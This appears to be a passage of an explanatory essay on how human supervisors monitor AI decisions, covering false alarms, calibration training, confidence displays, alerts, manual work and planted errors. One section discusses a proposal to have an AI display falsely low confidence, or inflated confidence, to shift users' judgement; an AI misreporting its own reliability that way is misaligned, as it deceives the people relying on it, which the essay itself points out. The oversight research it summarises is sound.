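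Automatic alarms have the same problem. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that when hazards are rare, an alarm that misses few of them will produce many false alarms, and that people may then start to ignore it. A supervisor may likewise learn to ignore her own suspicions if 98 or 99 out of 100 turn out to be wrong. This might be a reasonable response to her experience, even though it would look like complacency.

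How she should respond to a flag depends on how much harm or extra work a false alarm causes. If she can ask for a second opinion before the decision takes effect, 50 unnecessary checks a week may be acceptable in return for catching most of the errors. If she instead overrides the AI every time she flags a decision, and each decision has only two possible answers, she turns 4,995 correct decisions into wrong ones and leaves 30 errors in place. Accuracy falls to about 95%, from the 99.9% the AI would have achieved without her. Overriding every flagged decision would be worthwhile only if letting a bad decision through did more than 71 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

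## What helps people who watch an AI judge it and themselves accurately?

A supervisor can find more of an AI's errors if she knows how reliable her own judgement is, knows how reliable the AI is, and looks at the right cases. Many experiments on how to help people do this involve people who take an AI's advice and then give a final answer. Applying their results to someone who only watches, or who has to notice an error before she can veto it, is an extrapolation.

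### Why feedback is often missing

The most direct remedy is real-time feedback. In Li and colleagues' 2025 experiment, it weakened confidence alignment when observers, peers and people with an AI advisor were analyzed together. But this feedback isn't available for many real decisions.

The right answer may not be known for years, as when a bank waits to see whether a borrower repays. It may be expensive to find, because someone has to pay a specialist to re-examine the case. Sometimes people disagree about what it is, for example when an AI decides whether a comment is offensive. An organisation that could find the right answer cheaply and at once would have little need for the AI's prediction.

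Supervisors can misjudge an AI when they learn about only some of its mistakes. Suppose an AI approves 800 of 1,000 loan applications and 40 of those borrowers default. It also rejects 60 people who would have repaid. Its supervisor eventually learns about the 40 bad approvals but never about the 60 bad rejections. She will think the AI is too lenient, although most of its mistakes were rejecting people it should have approved.

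### Training people's self-confidence

An organisation can still give people feedback on old cases with known outcomes before they start work. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared this with two other ways of training self-confidence. They asked 241 people to predict incomes from the same census data that Li and colleagues used, without an AI. After ten warm-up questions, everyone answered 20 more. A control group had no training, and the others had one of these:

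- **Thinking the opposite:** before rating their confidence, people named features of the profile that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- **Betting:** people could stake up to 10 coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth $1.
- **Feedback session:** people first answered 20 extra questions. After each one they learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.

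Thinking the opposite and the feedback session both produced a lower expected calibration error than no training. Betting made no significant difference. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may not have cared enough about losing coins, which is plausible because the most anyone could lose on a question was 5 cents.

The betting rules are another likely reason. A right answer won the amount staked and a wrong one lost it, so a 10-coin bet has an expected gain of 1 coin for someone who is 55% sure and 9 coins for someone who is 95% sure. Both should bet the maximum, so neither has a financial reason to work out how sure she is.

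The two successful methods have different drawbacks. People found thinking the opposite more complex and mentally demanding, and it slows every decision. The feedback session did not make the task less pleasant, but it takes time and requires cases with known answers. The untrained group's confidence was the worst calibrated, yet they rated it more appropriate than the two successful groups rated theirs, so asking supervisors whether they need this training is a poor way to find out.

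It is less clear that the training changed people's confidence. All three methods also made people more accurate, which would improve an overconfident person's calibration even if her confidence stayed the same. People who took the feedback session also got 20 more practice questions with answers. Ma and colleagues found no significant change in the proportion of overconfident or underconfident answers.

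They then tested the feedback session on people with an AI advisor that was right 75% of the time. The 57 of 117 participants who took the session first were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, slightly more often than the AI. They were less likely than untrained people to end up wrong when the AI was right, but no less likely to end up wrong when the AI was wrong. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The training seems to have helped mainly by improving people's first answers, and less by helping them choose when to follow the AI.

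The training did make people more likely to go with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, when the two disagreed. They made fewer errors when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, meaning it was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more errors when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. A supervisor with this training would therefore depend more on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy.

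None of these experiments tested people who only watched an AI. But the session takes place before the work begins, so observers and supervisors could take it too, even in jobs where they never learn which decisions were right.

### Correcting the confidence the AI displays

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how much people depend on an AI's confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

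The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) on puzzles where its confidence was calibrated, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) where it was miscalibrated.

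Most of the lost benefit probably came from people ignoring good advice. Fregosi and colleagues scored how often people who started with a wrong answer kept it despite correct advice. A score above 1 means they kept it more often than they corrected it. The score was 0.54 on the calibrated puzzles and 6.29 on the miscalibrated ones. A similar score for giving up a right answer after wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46, so even on the miscalibrated puzzles people kept their right answers more often than they gave them up.

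These results exaggerate what an organisation would gain by calibrating a real AI. When a well-calibrated AI gives 80% confidence, it is still wrong in one case out of five, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. They compared cases where the confidence label happened to match whether the AI was right with cases where it did not, and any realistic AI produces both. The two sets also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the difference in results may be due to difficulty.

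In an earlier study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, the group behind the confidence alignment experiment (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Every participant had an AI advisor that was right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group. In the first experiment, 126 people had no help in judging the AI. In the second, the researchers told another 126 whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice questions.

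| AI's average confidence | People who noticed it was too low or too high, without help | With help | Accuracy gained with the AI, without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

A 10-point error in the AI's average confidence removed more than a third of the benefit of its advice. Most people did not notice the error without help. Help made them much better at noticing it, but hardly changed how much they gained from the advice. People who learned that their AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. They trusted its predictions less than people without help did, although the AI was equally accurate for both groups.

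The wording may have contributed to this. The explanation of overconfidence described an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The real gap was 10 points. A warning such as "when this AI reports 80% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time" might have been more useful, because people would know how much to adjust. The two experiments also recruited people separately, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within each.

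Another option is to hide the AI's confidence. In Ma and colleagues' first study, 50 people saw an AI's confidence alongside its predictions and 44 saw only the predictions. The two groups did not differ significantly in calibration or accuracy. People who saw the AI's confidence followed less of its wrong advice but also less of its right advice. The study, which made a comparison that Li and colleagues' 2025 experiment lacked, found no evidence that hiding the AI's confidence protects people's calibration, but with groups this small it could easily have missed a modest effect.

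All of these participants were taking advice from an AI. An observer makes no decisions that a badly calibrated AI could harm, but she may still misjudge the AI. Poor calibration is a greater risk for a supervisor, especially if she uses the AI's confidence to choose which cases to check.

### A less confident AI for overconfident people

Li and colleagues (2025) propose using confidence alignment deliberately: designers could pair overconfident people with an AI that displays lower confidence, so that their self-confidence moves towards the AI's. They suggest this might even help some patients with mental disorders that involve overconfidence. They did not test the idea, but the blood-cell experiment described earlier, whose participants were much like observers, supports it.

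The objection is that an AI that is right 80% of the time but displays 65% confidence gives people false information about itself. This can do harm even if it makes them less overconfident, as intended. Suppose that Ana is right 64% of the time but is 76% confident on average, and that her confidence moves a fifth of the way towards the AI's. Her confidence falls to about 74%, which is 2 points closer to her accuracy, but her estimate of the AI's accuracy becomes 15 points too low. If she has a veto and trusts whichever of the two is more confident, she will now override a typical decision that she would have let stand if the AI had displayed 80%.

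The 2024 study is consistent with this, as people gained much less from an underconfident AI than from a well-calibrated one. In that paper, Li and colleagues also warn that someone who can adjust an AI's confidence could manipulate users into choices that harm them. They leave open whether well-intentioned adjustments should be allowed.

Fregosi and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou showed that making an AI appear more confident than it should be can also sometimes improve people's accuracy, because people interpret probabilities poorly. Fregosi and colleagues consider this risky where mistakes are costly, since their own participants did badly when the AI's confidence was misleading.

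The proposal is easier to defend for people who only observe and don't influence decisions, but their views may matter later if someone asks them whether to keep using the system. A more honest version would use the cautious AI only in training, explain its purpose afterwards, and show accurate confidence during real work. Some of the effect should last, as it did in the 2025 experiment. Li and colleagues also suggest telling people how accurate they are, or how accurate others are on similar tasks, which would avoid the problem.

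### Alerts that point to doubtful cases

Alerts are meant to show people where to look, not to change what they think of themselves or the AI. Gaube and colleagues say automated warnings can support human overseers, for example an alarm when a key measure leaves its normal range. An organisation could also raise an alert whenever the AI's confidence is low.

Suppose 20 of an AI's 1,000 decisions are wrong and its supervisor has time to examine 100. If she picks them at random, she will examine about two of the errors. If the 100 decisions with the lowest confidence contain 14 of the errors, alerting her to those decisions would let her examine about seven times as many errors with the same effort.

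The drawback is that nobody examines the other 900 decisions, which contain the remaining six errors. An overconfident AI would leave more errors in that group. The supervisor could set aside ten of her 100 checks for decisions without an alert, but she would find one of the hidden errors only about once every 15 batches of 1,000.

People may also check less because they assume that the alerts have done the checking for them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found something like this when they varied how finely a language model's uncertainty was displayed. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before answering. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

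| What people saw | Agreement with the model | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | No increase | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | No increase | Less confidence in their own answers, and fewer outside checks |
| Doubtful words highlighted | Increased | – |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The scores for each step were meant to help people find the weak points in an answer, but people who saw them did less independent checking. This is worrying because the scores could show high confidence in wrong answers. The researchers deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, so that the scores would be as unreliable as they are in practice.

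The three displays differed not only in how detailed they were but also in how they calculated uncertainty and whether they showed it as a bar, a diagram or coloured text. The results are better evidence about these displays than about fine detail in general. The participants were also taking advice, and a supervisor who monitors many decisions may respond differently to an alert about an entire case.

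### Periodic manual work

Supervisors could also occasionally do the job themselves. This would maintain the skills that Bainbridge expected them to lose, and remind them what a difficult case looks like. If someone checked their answers afterwards, they would also learn how often they are right.

The gauge-monitoring experiments provide some indirect evidence. People who had been missing faults caught more of them after the researchers switched the automation off. But this happened at the end of the experiment, so the improvement might have disappeared once the automation came back on. Participants could respond to the faults they noticed, so they were supervisors rather than observers.

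The main drawback is that manual work hands decisions to someone who may be worse at them. If a person who is right 63.85% of the time takes over one case in ten from an AI that is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy falls by

0.10 × (80 − 63.85) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

In some jobs, the supervisor can avoid this by writing down her own decision before she sees the AI's, while the AI's decision still takes effect. Li and colleagues' observers did so on every question. The method requires only her time and gives the organisation a record of how often she and the AI disagree. It works for loan applications but not for steering a ship, where only one of them can be in control.

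### Planted errors

Another way to keep a supervisor alert is to plant wrong decisions among the ones she monitors. The supervisor in the earlier example flags 70% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. She reviews 1,000 decisions a week, of which one is wrong. If her employer adds ten planted errors, she catches about eight errors a week instead of fewer than one, and the proportion of her flags that are errors rises from 1.4% to about 13%, which gives her more reason to take her suspicions seriously.

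Planted errors also provide feedback that real work lacks, because the employer knows the right answers. Without them, the employer cannot calculate what proportion of the AI's errors a supervisor catches, since nobody knows about the ones she misses. Ten planted errors a week would give the employer a reasonable estimate after two or three months.

Both planted-error tests described earlier studied people whose approval was required, not observers or supervisors with a veto. Anthropic's test with a planted command measured how often people refuse a dangerous action, but not whether planting such commands makes them more careful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, obvious defects did little to help programmers find silent ones, so planted errors probably need to be as hard to spot as real ones.

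That makes planted errors expensive to produce, and they have other drawbacks. The employer has to make sure that they never take effect, even if the supervisor misses them. Each one also takes up time she could have used for a real decision. And if nobody tells her which errors were planted, she will think the AI is wrong about 11 times as often as it is, and may start to override it when she should not. Telling her soon after each one would prevent this and let her know whether she had caught it.
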